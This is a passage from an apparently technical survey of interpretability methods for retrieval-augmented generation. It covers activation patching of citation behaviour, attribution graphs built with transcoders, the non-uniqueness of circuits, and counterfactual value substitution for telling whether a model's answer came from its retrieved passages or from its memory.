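The procedure above, called denoising, copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the clean answer. A researcher can also copy corrupted activations into the clean run, which is called noising, to test whether the component is necessary for that answer.

Suppose the clean prompt contains both passages A and B, and the corrupted prompt changes the year in both. One attention head copies the year from A and another copies it from B. If either head is enough to produce the answer, restoring one in the corrupted run brings back "1932", but breaking one in the clean run has no effect because the other still works. When the model needs two components together, such as one that identifies the designer's bridge from passage C and another that finds its date, restoring only one doesn't bring back the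 answer, but breaking either one removes it.

| How the two components combine | Restoring one | Breaking one |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Brings back the answer | No effect |
| The model needs both | No effect | Removes the answer |

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in an idealised model, patching one component can flip a decision even when deleting any single component (ablation) would leave it unchanged.

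Restoring also tends to favour late components, because their saved activations already reflect what the earlier layers computed from the clean prompt. In the extreme case, copying the whole residual stream at the last position after the final layer always gives a score of 1, regardless of which components produced the answer.

### How Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss used activation patching to study when a model adds a citation. They ran short factual questions from the PopQA dataset, each with two different documents: one that contained the answer, such as the sentence about Kampala, and a distractor with the same structure but about something else. They measured the logit of an opening square bracket, which starts a citation, minus the logit of a full stop. To reduce noise, they used only questions that followed one sentence template and on which the model was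 clearly more likely to cite the relevant document than the distractor.

The effects began in the earliest layers. An MLP in layer 0 changed the representation of "Uganda" in the document, and this information then reached the word "Uganda" in the question. Patching the activation at that word was enough to restore or break the citing behaviour. Because the question's text was identical in both runs, the activation must have contained information about the document. Van Dort and Heuss interpret it as a marker that the document mentions the entity in the question.

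Many heads and MLPs in layers 10 to 20 also contributed. Corrupting one of them, head 8 in layer 15 (L15H8), removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour. Restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%, as you would expect if the model needed several components to work together to cite. An MLP in layer 16 and head L24H13 raised the logit of the bracket relative to the full stop, but this measure can't show whether they encouraged a citation or discouraged the end of the sentence.

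Van Dort and Heuss found that the model's representation at the answer token was not among the decisive drivers of whether it cites. They had expected this representation of the answer to be central if citations were faithful. They conclude that a separate process, running alongside the one that produces the answer, may determine whether the model cites.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. The model predicts the citation marker from the end of the answer, so every influence on the marker must eventually reach that position, and the late effects were concentrated there. The finding presumably concerns the answer's representation before those signals arrive. The comparison is also a problem because the prompt told the model to answer from its own knowledge if the document was irrelevant, so the model may well have written "Kampala" in both runs. Components that represent "Kampala" would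 then behave much the same in both, and patching could not detect them even if the citation depended on them.

The evidence for entity matching is better, and it fits the earlier experiments in which planted words attracted citations. But the distractor lacked both the entity and the answer, so the comparison does not fully separate their effects. A sharper test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. If the model cites documents because they match the entity, it should cite this one too.

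Entity matching is also a reasonable but crude way to judge relevance. Like the planted words, it doesn't show that the answer came from memory.

### Scaling components as a causal check

Components that matter on carefully selected pairs of prompts may not matter elsewhere. To check this, van Dort and Heuss took the components they had found, multiplied their outputs by a constant, and observed how often the model cited sources.

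| Test | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing citations on PopQA | 1.2 | The model added over 90% of them |
| Spurious citations on PopQA | 0.6 | 9 of 13 disappeared |
| Strictly correct citations on HotpotQA | 1.2 | The rate rose from 0.001 to 0.024 |

The first two interventions had little effect on whether the answers were correct. With only thirteen spurious citations, though, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 87%.

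When van Dort and Heuss scaled the components by the same factor for every question in PopQA, scaling up produced more correct citations but also slightly more spurious ones, and scaling down reduced both. The best overall result came from a factor of only 1.1. This suggests that the components mostly control how readily the model cites rather than how well it distinguishes correct citations from spurious ones.

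The same explanation could account for much of the improvement on HotpotQA. Strictly correct citations there include every document the question requires and no others, and the unmodified model almost never produced them. A model that starts citing more often will sometimes cite the right set without having become better at choosing documents. With a factor of 1.3, the number of responses with both a correct answer and strictly correct citations rose from 4 to 124 out of 6,808. Some of the remaining failures were only formatting errors, such as writing "from Document 1" instead of using a marker.

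These interventions are good evidence that the components affect citing in this model, including on prompts unlike those used to find them. They don't show that the components track whether the model used the document. Nor do they show how the components are connected, since patching L15H8 does not reveal which earlier components it draws on or which later ones depend on it. Path patching can test this by letting a patched value reach only one chosen later component. Van Dort and Heuss leave that to future work, along with other models and templates. (Attribution graphs, the subject of the next section, are another way to map connections.)

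### Components that produce the answer

Van Dort and Heuss did not map how the model produces the answer, so they could not check whether answering and citing use the same components. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) looked for the circuits that produce answers in Phi-3, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B. A circuit is a set of components and connections that accounts for a particular behaviour.

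The researchers used 1,000 factual questions with passages. To make a model answer from the passage, they replaced the true answer in the text with a similar one, for example by changing the Space Needle's location from Seattle to New York. To make it answer from memory, they replaced the true answer with something meaningless, such as a dash. They then tried to disrupt each kind of answer by copying in activations from a prompt about an unrelated subject.

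Patching about ten attention heads lowered the average probability of an answer from the passage below 0.05. For answers from memory, patching had a large effect only with more than 30 heads, and these answers depended more on MLPs. The most important components for the two kinds of answer overlapped little. However, one MLP layer in Llama-3-8B also strongly affected answers from the passage. The experiment did not cover the common case in which the passage and memory agree, as they may in the bridge example.

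Basu and colleagues found that one head's attention weights identified the source of an answer well enough to build an attribution method on them. But the heads they used for attribution also attended strongly to the answer in the passage when the model answered from memory, so a head can attend to those words even when the model's answer doesn't depend on them.

Other methods look for relevant components without replacing any activations. Li and colleagues converted the output of each head and MLP directly into a distribution over next tokens, then compared these distributions with and without the sentence that ARC-JSD had ranked highest. This shows which components' direct contributions changed, but not whether the answer depended on them.

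*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) compared internal signals at 572 citations, 107 of them wrong, that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote in long reports. Correct citations tended to come with larger MLP updates. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to treat strong MLP activity as a sign that the model ignored its sources.

### How much the results depend on the method

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways to corrupt a prompt about a fact. One swaps the subject for a similar one, and the other adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of the MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping because noise may put the model in a state that ordinary text would never produce. The distractor documents in the citation study are consistent with this advice.

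*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows that two interventions on the same neurons can give different results. Qwen3-0.6B answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right option by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect either. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so they apparently contained nothing specific to the question, even though the model relied on them.

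This also limits what scaling can show. Amplifying a component may make a model cite more often even if the component contains no information about the document. The objection applies less to Van Dort and Heuss because they found their components by patching between two documents, which has an effect only if the activations differ.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much an analyst's choices can change the conclusion. GPT-2 small completed sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Mahale ran automated circuit searches with 15,840 combinations of settings, each setting taken from a published implementation, and 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed procedure turned each circuit into a short statement for a regulatory file, giving the layers mainly responsible and the circuit's size.

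Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41%) attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common (28%) to late layers. Standardising the metric reduced the disagreement to 59.4%, a larger reduction than standardising any other single choice. Some of the disagreement was only about circuit size, but 27% of pairs still disagreed about the layers when Mahale compared circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement.

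The study covers one small model and one task, and its grid gives odd combinations of settings the same weight as sensible ones. Even so, anyone who reports that a behaviour depends on "late layers" should check that the claim still holds under a different metric.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, also found that a component's measured effect varies widely from one input to the next, even when researchers calculate it exactly. Small changes to the data or settings produced very different circuits. An average over questions that share one template, as in the citation study, may therefore be a poor guide to other templates or to any single answer.

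### Components that compensate for each other

In GPT-2 small, three attention heads help copy the right name into sentences like the one about John and Mary. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three reduces the logit difference between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensate.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes similar compensation between attention layers when models recall facts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found this compensation in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied considerably between prompts.

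To find such backups, Gong and colleagues remove the main heads, which they call S, and then see which other components have become more important:

growth(u) = effect of removing u after S − effect of removing u from the intact model

This score identified the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small with an AUROC of 0.941, which is the probability of ranking a random backup above a random other head. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. However, computing the score requires knowing the main heads in advance.

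Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent backups are often counterweights that were active all along. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference for "1932" and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the difference falls by 2 instead of 3. The drop is smaller only because the neuron has stopped opposing the head, but it looks as if the neuron has compensated for the loss.

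One study examined four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. Sixty-eight of 81 downstream units, such as neurons, responded roughly in proportion to the signal from the one or two main neurons, and 52 of these 68 opposed it.

The fall of 2 is the head's real net effect on the answer if the neuron is a counterweight, but it understates the head's contribution in the normal run if a dormant backup has added 1 after the removal. Both kinds of component may exist. If there were backups in the citation study, the 60% figure for L15H8 would be, if anything, too low, and some heads with small scores may matter more than they seem to.

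### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even if every measurement were exact, more than one circuit might explain the same behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on a network small enough to check exhaustively. They trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and on average 536 ways to interpret each circuit as a series of logical steps. The number of valid explanations was higher in larger networks and lower in networks trained on several tasks at once.

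Toy networks may be unrepresentative, but Yavuz found something similar in small language models. To answer one question about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the model first had to identify Simba. When Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with values from a simpler question whose answer was "Simba", the model preferred "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 and found that four neurons were enough to change the preference in Qwen3-1.7B.

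Yavuz repeated this with other two-step questions. In some of the cases where patching all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer, at least two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. This was true in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. A list of neurons that changes an answer may therefore be only one of several, as with the minimal sets of passages in the designer question.

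*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "strong non-uniqueness" for cases in which two circuits with little overlap both preserve a model's performance. It is unclear how serious this is.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for copying sequences of common or rare tokens from five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters). The circuits looked different, but those found with rare tokens generally worked on common ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that recur. *Certified Circuits* (2026) also aims to find circuits that stay stable when the examples change.

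Mahale's circuits, by contrast, agreed in function hardly more than expected by chance. This is probably because Makou and colleagues varied only the inputs, while Mahale also varied the search method. Repeating a search can average out noise from particular examples, but it can't correct for the choice of metric if every repetition uses the same one.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that whether an explanation must be unique depends on its purpose. To make a model cite more often, it is enough to find one set of components that works, as van Dort and Heuss did. But if two separate sets of heads could each have produced the citation in "1932 [A]", naming only one doesn't fully explain why the model wrote it. Naming only passage A is incomplete in the same way when passage B also gives the year.

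The claim that a model follows a general rule, such as citing documents that mention the entity in the question, is easier to defend than a list of the attention heads responsible. Researchers can test the rule by changing the documents, and many different circuits could implement it. The list of heads, however, may change with the prompt template, the metric and the threshold for including a head.

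## Tracing how evidence flows through the model

An attribution graph maps the connections between a model's internal components that lead to a single output. Its nodes are tokens or internal features, and each edge is an estimate of how much one node contributed to a later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic presented the method in *Circuit Tracing*. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) used it in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* to compare right and wrong answers based on retrieved passages.

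### Building an attribution graph

The neurons in an MLP layer make poor nodes, because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore replace the MLP layers with transcoders. In its basic form, a transcoder is a separate network that learns to imitate one layer:

a = JumpReLU(W_enc x)

ŷ = W_dec a

Here x is the residual stream going into the layer, a contains the transcoder's feature activations, and ŷ is the transcoder's approximation of the layer's output. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises both approximation errors and active features, so only a small fraction of features are active on any token. Researchers can label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

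Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, whose features can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. Their largest one for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, the error was 21.7%. When they replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. (The test was fairly hard, because it left out tokens that the original model predicted with more than 80% confidence.)

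To get closer to the original model on one particular prompt, they do the following:

1. Run the original model and save its attention weights and the factors it uses to normalise (rescale) its vectors.
2. Replace the MLP layers with transcoders, and add back whatever the transcoders got wrong as separate error nodes.
3. Hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their saved values. The features' thresholds are then the only non-linear steps left.
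4. Work backwards from the chosen logit. The contribution of node s to node t is the activation of s multiplied by the weight of the connection between them.

With the error nodes included, the substitute model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

Suppose the bridge prompt contains only passage A, and the graph has three nodes. P is a feature active on "1932" in the passage, F is a feature at the end of the prompt that promotes the output "1932", and the third node is the logit of "1932". P's activation is 2. The weights are 1.5 from P to F, 0.5 from P to the logit and 0.8 from F to the logit.

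- P contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3 to F. This is above F's threshold of 2, so F has an activation of 3.
- P contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 directly to the logit.
- F contributes 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 to the logit.

The logit is therefore 3.4, of which 2.4 came through F. This breakdown is exact only for this run. If P's activation fell to 1, F would receive 1.5 and switch off, and the logit would drop to 0.5, not the 1.7 expected from the breakdown.

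Real graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output over all paths, using the same matrix formula that Walker and Ewetz later applied to written reasoning. Keeping only the top tenth of the nodes typically loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Long prompts are still a problem. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to judge whether generated code is correct, skipped prompts of more than 550 characters. Five retrieved passages would usually be several times longer.

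Guo and colleagues simplify the graph by summing the contributions between all the features on one token and all the features on another. In the example, the nodes become the year in passage A, the last token of the prompt and the year in the answer. A merged edge shows that something passed between two tokens, but not whether it was the year or the name of the bridge. If the contributions keep their signs, strong positive and negative ones can also cancel.

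### How the graphs of right and wrong answers differ

Guo and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct reason step by step about questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, which all require facts from several passages. They used Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to grade the answers, then built graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each dataset and compared six measures of the graphs' shape. The table shows four of these measures, with their values for the three-node example.

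| Measure | Definition | Three-node example | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path depth | Edges in the longest path | 2 | Deeper |
| Density | Edges ÷ (nodes × (nodes − 1)) | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 | Denser |
| Fragmentation | Share of three-node groups with no edges | 0 | Less fragmented |
| Concentration | Highest PageRank of any node | 0.52 | Less concentrated |

PageRank is high for nodes that receive edges from other high-ranking nodes. A high maximum means that one token dominates the flow of information. The value of 0.52 is for the usual damping factor of 0.85 and unweighted edges.

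Correct answers also relied more on the middle layers, roughly 8 to 18, while incorrect answers relied more on earlier layers. Qwen3-8B showed the same general differences in graph shape. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model combines evidence over many steps when it answers correctly and takes shortcuts when it doesn't.

One of the two remaining measures, the average number of edges per node, adds little because it can be calculated from the density and the number of nodes. The other, the share of branching groups, was higher for correct answers. Guo and colleagues define a branching group as two nodes that both point to a third, but they interpret the higher share as a sign that one node passes information to several others, which is the opposite pattern.

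They then looked for the origin of the errors, using 667 MuSiQue questions with a mixture of supporting and distracting passages. They sorted tokens into three groups: the question, the parts of the answer that match retrieved text, and the rest of the answer. For each layer, they added up the contributions from group X to group Y:

A(X → Y) = Σ_i Σ_j a(i → j)

where i runs over the tokens in X and j over those in Y.

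When the model answered correctly, more of the flow was between tokens of the question, especially in layers 0 to 7, a pattern Guo and colleagues call question-constrained evidence grounding. When it answered incorrectly, more of the flow went from the question to the parts of the answer that matched retrieved text, which they call surface-aligned evidence grounding.

Suppose the user asks when the designer's best-known bridge opened, and one passage gives the opening year of one of the designer's minor bridges. That passage mentions the designer, a bridge and a year, so it superficially matches the question. To reject it, the model has to keep using the words "best-known" while it reads the passages.

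This account of such errors is plausible, but the measurements support it only indirectly. None of the three groups contains the passages, so the sums don't measure how much information the answer took from the passages. An answer that copies more words from the passages has more tokens in the matching group, which could raise that group's total even if the model processed the question in the same way.

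### Whether the shape of a graph explains an error

Guo and colleagues call incorrect answers "unfaithful", but their labels are based only on whether an answer was right. If the model ignored the passages and answered correctly from memory, the graph for that answer would still count as an example of good use of evidence.

The correct and incorrect answers also came from different questions, so question difficulty may explain some of the differences. Length could matter too, because a model that writes out more steps creates more tokens for a path to pass through. But length probably doesn't explain everything, since longer texts would normally have less dense graphs, and the graphs of correct answers were denser.

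Guo and colleagues trained a classifier to detect wrong answers from the graphs, using 500 graphs from each dataset for training and validation and another 500 for testing. As a baseline, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The graph classifier was more accurate on all three datasets, by an average of 11.53%. This comparison favours the graphs because only the classifier learned from labelled answers.

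Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, though without retrieval. They used graphs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's computation to detect wrong steps in its reasoning, and their baselines included classifiers trained on its internal activations. On arithmetic, the graph method had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.76 for the best baseline and 0.54 for the trained classifiers. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, the graph method scored 0.70 and the best baseline scored 0.63.

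Graph shape therefore seems to contain information about errors that simpler methods miss, but it is far from a reliable way to detect them. To catch 95% of the wrong steps on GSM8K, the method would also flag 80% of the correct ones. The signs of error also differed between tasks, and Zhao and colleagues think the method needs too much computation for routine use.

Neither classifier shows that a shallow graph causes an error. For that, Guo and colleagues changed the flow of information directly, by rescaling attention weights while Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered the 667 questions. In the lower layers, they multiplied attention between question tokens by 1.5 and attention directed at the retrieved passages by 0.5. In the higher layers, they strengthened the link between the question and the generated text by a factor of 1.5. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers.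 (They describe this as a 9% improvement, which is a relative figure, so the 11.53% may be relative as well.)

This is better evidence than the correlations, because changing the attention changed the answers. But they made all three changes at once and compared the result only with the unmodified model. Weakening attention to the passages might have helped simply by reducing the distractors' influence. They also seem to have tested the changes on the same questions where they found the pattern.

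The two worked examples don't fit the surface-matching account very well either. In one, asked which character a singer played in a film, the model named the singer. In the other, it replied that the passages didn't mention the date of a military landing. Both times it had stopped too early rather than copying a distractor. After the intervention, it completed the missing step and answered correctly.

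### Why the model attended to a passage

The intervention changed attention, which the graphs hold fixed. A graph can show that information came from passage A, but not why the model attended to A.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a prompt that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph correctly traces this output back to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the interesting step, which is how the model found the name that had followed "Aunt". They write that in many cases this omission makes their graphs "essentially useless".

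Answering from retrieved documents depends heavily on this step. A graph for "1932" would lead back to the year in passage A, but it wouldn't explain why the model chose that year over one in a passage about another bridge. More recent work still holds attention fixed, such as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) and *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces an image generator.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to attention in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Before softmax, an attention head's score for a pair of positions depends on the vectors at both of them:

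score = x_qᵀ W x_k ≈ Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (v_iᵀ W v_j)

Here x_q is the vector at the attending position, x_k is the vector at a position that may be attended to, and W contains the head's weights. The right-hand side splits each vector into features, each with an activation a and a direction v. Each term in the sum is the contribution of one pair of features, one from each position.

In the Aunt Sally example, features for the names of aunts and uncles contributed heavily. When Kamath and colleagues removed those features from the "Sally" token in the relevant heads' attention calculations, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead.

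The same analysis could show whether a head attends to a passage because the passage names the bridge in the question. Van Dort and Heuss inferred such entity matching from activation patching but did not trace how it works. However, the method explains only the raw scores, and after softmax, the attention each position receives also depends on the scores of the other positions. A researcher still has to inspect the scores by hand to find out why the model ignored a different passage. The extended method also uses features that reconstruct the residual stream, so contributions through MLP layers are no longer exactly linear.

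Another approach is to simplify attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further so that most attention connections have no effect. In ten graphs, the resulting model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the contributions. The explanation applies to the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

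### How far to trust the substitutes

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an attribution graph built with transcoders explains the substitute model, and explains the original only if the substitute is faithful to it. Matching outputs can't establish faithfulness, because two different mechanisms may produce the same outputs.

Intervening on the original model is a better test. Ameisen and colleagues switched off individual features in that model and measured the effects on later features, which had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence estimated from the graphs. Changes in the substitute model were fairly similar to those in the original one layer later but diverged increasingly over further layers. Long paths are therefore the least certain part of a graph, and path depth is one of the main differences that Guo and colleagues report.

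Path depth also depends on the type of transcoder. For one prompt about capital cities, the paths in the graph had an average length of 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The per-layer version produced a seven-step path made up entirely of features for Copenhagen, and the cross-layer version reduced all of these to features in the first layer.

Guo and colleagues seem to have used per-layer transcoders, so some of the extra depth in correct answers could come from the same features repeated across layers rather than from additional reasoning. Their paper leaves unclear whether such repetition would add depth, because it defines each node as a token at a particular layer but describes merging features by token alone, which would hide the repetition.

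Some of the features may also be artifacts of training. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In late layers, features that closely matched a single neuron accounted for about half or more of all feature activity. The other features varied more between training runs and did not match how the original MLP layer responds to small changes in its input.

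The matching features were rare in early layers, where Guo and colleagues say the errors start. Repeating their analysis with transcoders from a second training run would show whether this rarity affects their findings. Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a substitute from the most active neurons and a small trained correction. It reproduced the original model's output probabilities better than transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP layers' outputs less accurately.

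### Why agreement between methods is weak evidence

A researcher who doubts a set of feature scores might recalculate them with another method and check whether the results agree. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested how strongly such agreement supports the scores. SHAP is a family of methods for estimating Shapley values, here applied to internal features instead of passages.

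Researchers took features from layer 7 of GPT-2 small and trained a small neural network on them to predict whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They then scored 116 features with SHAP and two gradient-based methods. To measure each feature's actual effect, they increased its activation inside GPT-2 and recorded how much the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful" changed.

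The three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. Their correlations with the direction of the effects were slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Part of this gap may come from the design, since the scores explained the small network while the interventions tested GPT-2. The result still shows that methods can agree because they share inputs and assumptions. The correlation of 0.72 in Ameisen and colleagues' tests suggests that attribution graphs do better, although those tests measured effects on other features, not on the output.

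Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a clause with a positive or negative word, SHAP identified the affected features with an AUROC of 0.79. When they deleted the only such word in a sentence, the AUROC was 0.52, close to chance, even though GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. They suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect. Removing a passage from a RAG prompt might likewise change the answer clearly without an obvious change in any single feature.

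## Telling whether a statement came from a passage or from memory

The answer "1932 [A]" looks the same whether the model copied the year from passage A or recalled it and then cited A because A also gives it. Collecting more answers of this kind doesn't show which of the two happened.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) state this argument formally in *The Attribution Blind Spot*. Suppose an observer has only the question, the passages and the answer, written as the record O = (q, c, y). If two models produce the same probability distribution over O but take their answers from different sources, nothing calculated from O can identify the source.

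The two models may still behave differently on another input. If the passages gave the year as 1958, a model that copies the year would answer "1958", while one that recalls it from memory might still answer "1932". Researchers can learn something about the source of an answer by giving the model passages that contradict its memory.

### Replacing a value and asking again

Abbas and colleagues call their version of this test counterfactual value substitution. It works as follows:

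1. The model answers a question from retrieved passages, with citations.
2. Software finds a number, often a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages. It skips numbers that also appear in the question, because the question stays the same.
3. The software replaces this number with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles.
4. The model answers the question again from the edited passages.
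5. If the new answer gives the false number, the researchers label the claim contextual, meaning that it came from the passages. If it gives the original number, they label it parametric. They generally discard answers that give neither number or both.

For the bridge, the software might change 1932 to 1958. It has to make the change in both A and B, because if B still contained 1932, the model could read the date there and appear to have answered from memory.

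Abbas and colleagues tested six open-weight models on 800 questions from ASQA, a dataset of factual questions with long answers, and gave them five passages per question. By default, they shifted each stated year by 18 to 40 years.

| Model | Claims with a clear result | Labelled parametric | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% |
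| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% |

The rate rose with size among the Qwen models, although the intervals for the three largest overlap. The Llama model's rate was almost twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size, so the model family matters too. Nobody has run this test on frontier models, so extending the trend to them would be risky.

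The models cited sources for these parametric claims about as often as for any others. The four models with 3 billion parameters or more cited sources for 89% to 100% of them. After the edit, the cited passages gave a different number, so these citations were incorrect as well as unfaithful.

### How the edit affects the result

The rate depends on how far the researchers move the year.

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
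|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model may accept that the bridge opened in 1935 but sensibly reject 1790 as absurd. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the test partly measures resistance to contradicting evidence. They think the smallest change comes closest to measuring where an answer came from, which makes 4.6% and 8.5% the better estimates for these two models. Adding four example answers to a prompt that had none raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 5.4% to 12.6%. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference.

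An error in the first version of the test had a larger effect. The software replaced the number in the text of each passage but not in its title, so the model might receive a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" with 2029 in its text. If the model repeated 2016 from the title, it was using the passage, but the test labelled the answer parametric. Depending on the condition, 31% to 95% of the answers labelled parametric came from cases where the true number was still in a title or the question.

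Correcting this error lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers found the error only because human annotators disagreed with the automatic labels.

A model can be much more likely to give the original value if even one copy of it remains in the prompt. Yu and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 113 questions, each with a passage that contradicted its memory, and it gave the remembered answer 31.0% of the time. When the prompt contained evidence for both answers, this rose to 64.6%.

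### Answers that report the edit

Qwen2.5-14B gave the false number along with the true one and an objection to the source in 140 cases, about a quarter of its total. Llama-3.1-8B did this five times and Qwen2.5-7B once. When asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, for example, Qwen2.5-14B gave the planted year, 2029, and added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error.

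Abbas and colleagues count these answers as contextual because they assert the planted number. Leaving them out would raise the model's parametric rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Neither choice is quite right, because the planted number came from the passages but the objection drew on the model's training.

Three annotators also judged 120 of this model's answers without seeing the automatic labels. Their majority verdict matched the label in 83% of cases. In most disagreements, the model had followed the passage while objecting to it, and the annotators had called the answer parametric.

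### What the label reveals about the original answer

Value substitution shows only which source the model follows when the passages and its memory disagree. But a user who receives "1932 [A]" wants to know where the year came from when the passages and memory agreed. The label can be wrong about this in two ways.

| Source of the original "1932" | Answer after the edit | Label | Correct for the original answer? |
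|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 1958 | Contextual | Yes |
| Passages | 1932, because the model rejects the edit | Parametric | No |
| Memory | 1932 | Parametric | Yes |
| Memory | 1958, because the model accepts the correction | Contextual | No |

The case in the last row may be common. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of its claims. After the edit, it followed the passages on 191 of these. In the first run, the passages and the model's memory both contained the right number for those 191 claims, so the test can't show which one the model used. Up to about 53% of this model's original claims could therefore, in principle, have come from memory, although only 8.2% have the parametric label.

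These rates are also not directly comparable with the 57% that Wallat and colleagues found for Command R+. That figure is how often a planted phrase led the model to cite the passage containing it, even if the model had read the answer in another passage. Abbas and colleagues would label such an answer contextual.

Abbas and colleagues also note that the 57% comes from a condition designed to elicit such citations. They name the title error as the most important reason for the gap, but that error explains only why their own first estimates were too high. Wallat and colleagues did not replace any values, so it could not have affected their result.

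### Predicting the label without a second answer

Value substitution requires the model to write a second answer, and it works only on claims that contain a suitable number. About 70% of the ASQA answers contained one, compared with 17% and 22% on two other datasets. Abbas and colleagues therefore compared ten scores that might predict the label without generating a second answer. The table shows the mean AUROC over the six models.

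| What the score measures | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Effect of the passages on the prediction at the number's token (two versions) | 0.79 |
| Effect of the passages on the whole sentence or answer (two versions) | 0.67–0.70 |
| Sufficiency of a passage | 0.67 |
| Leave-one-out (two versions) | 0.61–0.62 |
| Necessity of a passage | 0.59 |
| Entailment | 0.51 |
| TrustMargin, based on likelihood margins | 0.46 |

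One of the two best scores uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ_w P(w) log P(w)

The score is the model's entropy without the passages minus its entropy with them, measured where it writes the number. If the passages hardly reduce the uncertainty, the model was probably already confident, and the claim is more likely to have come from memory.

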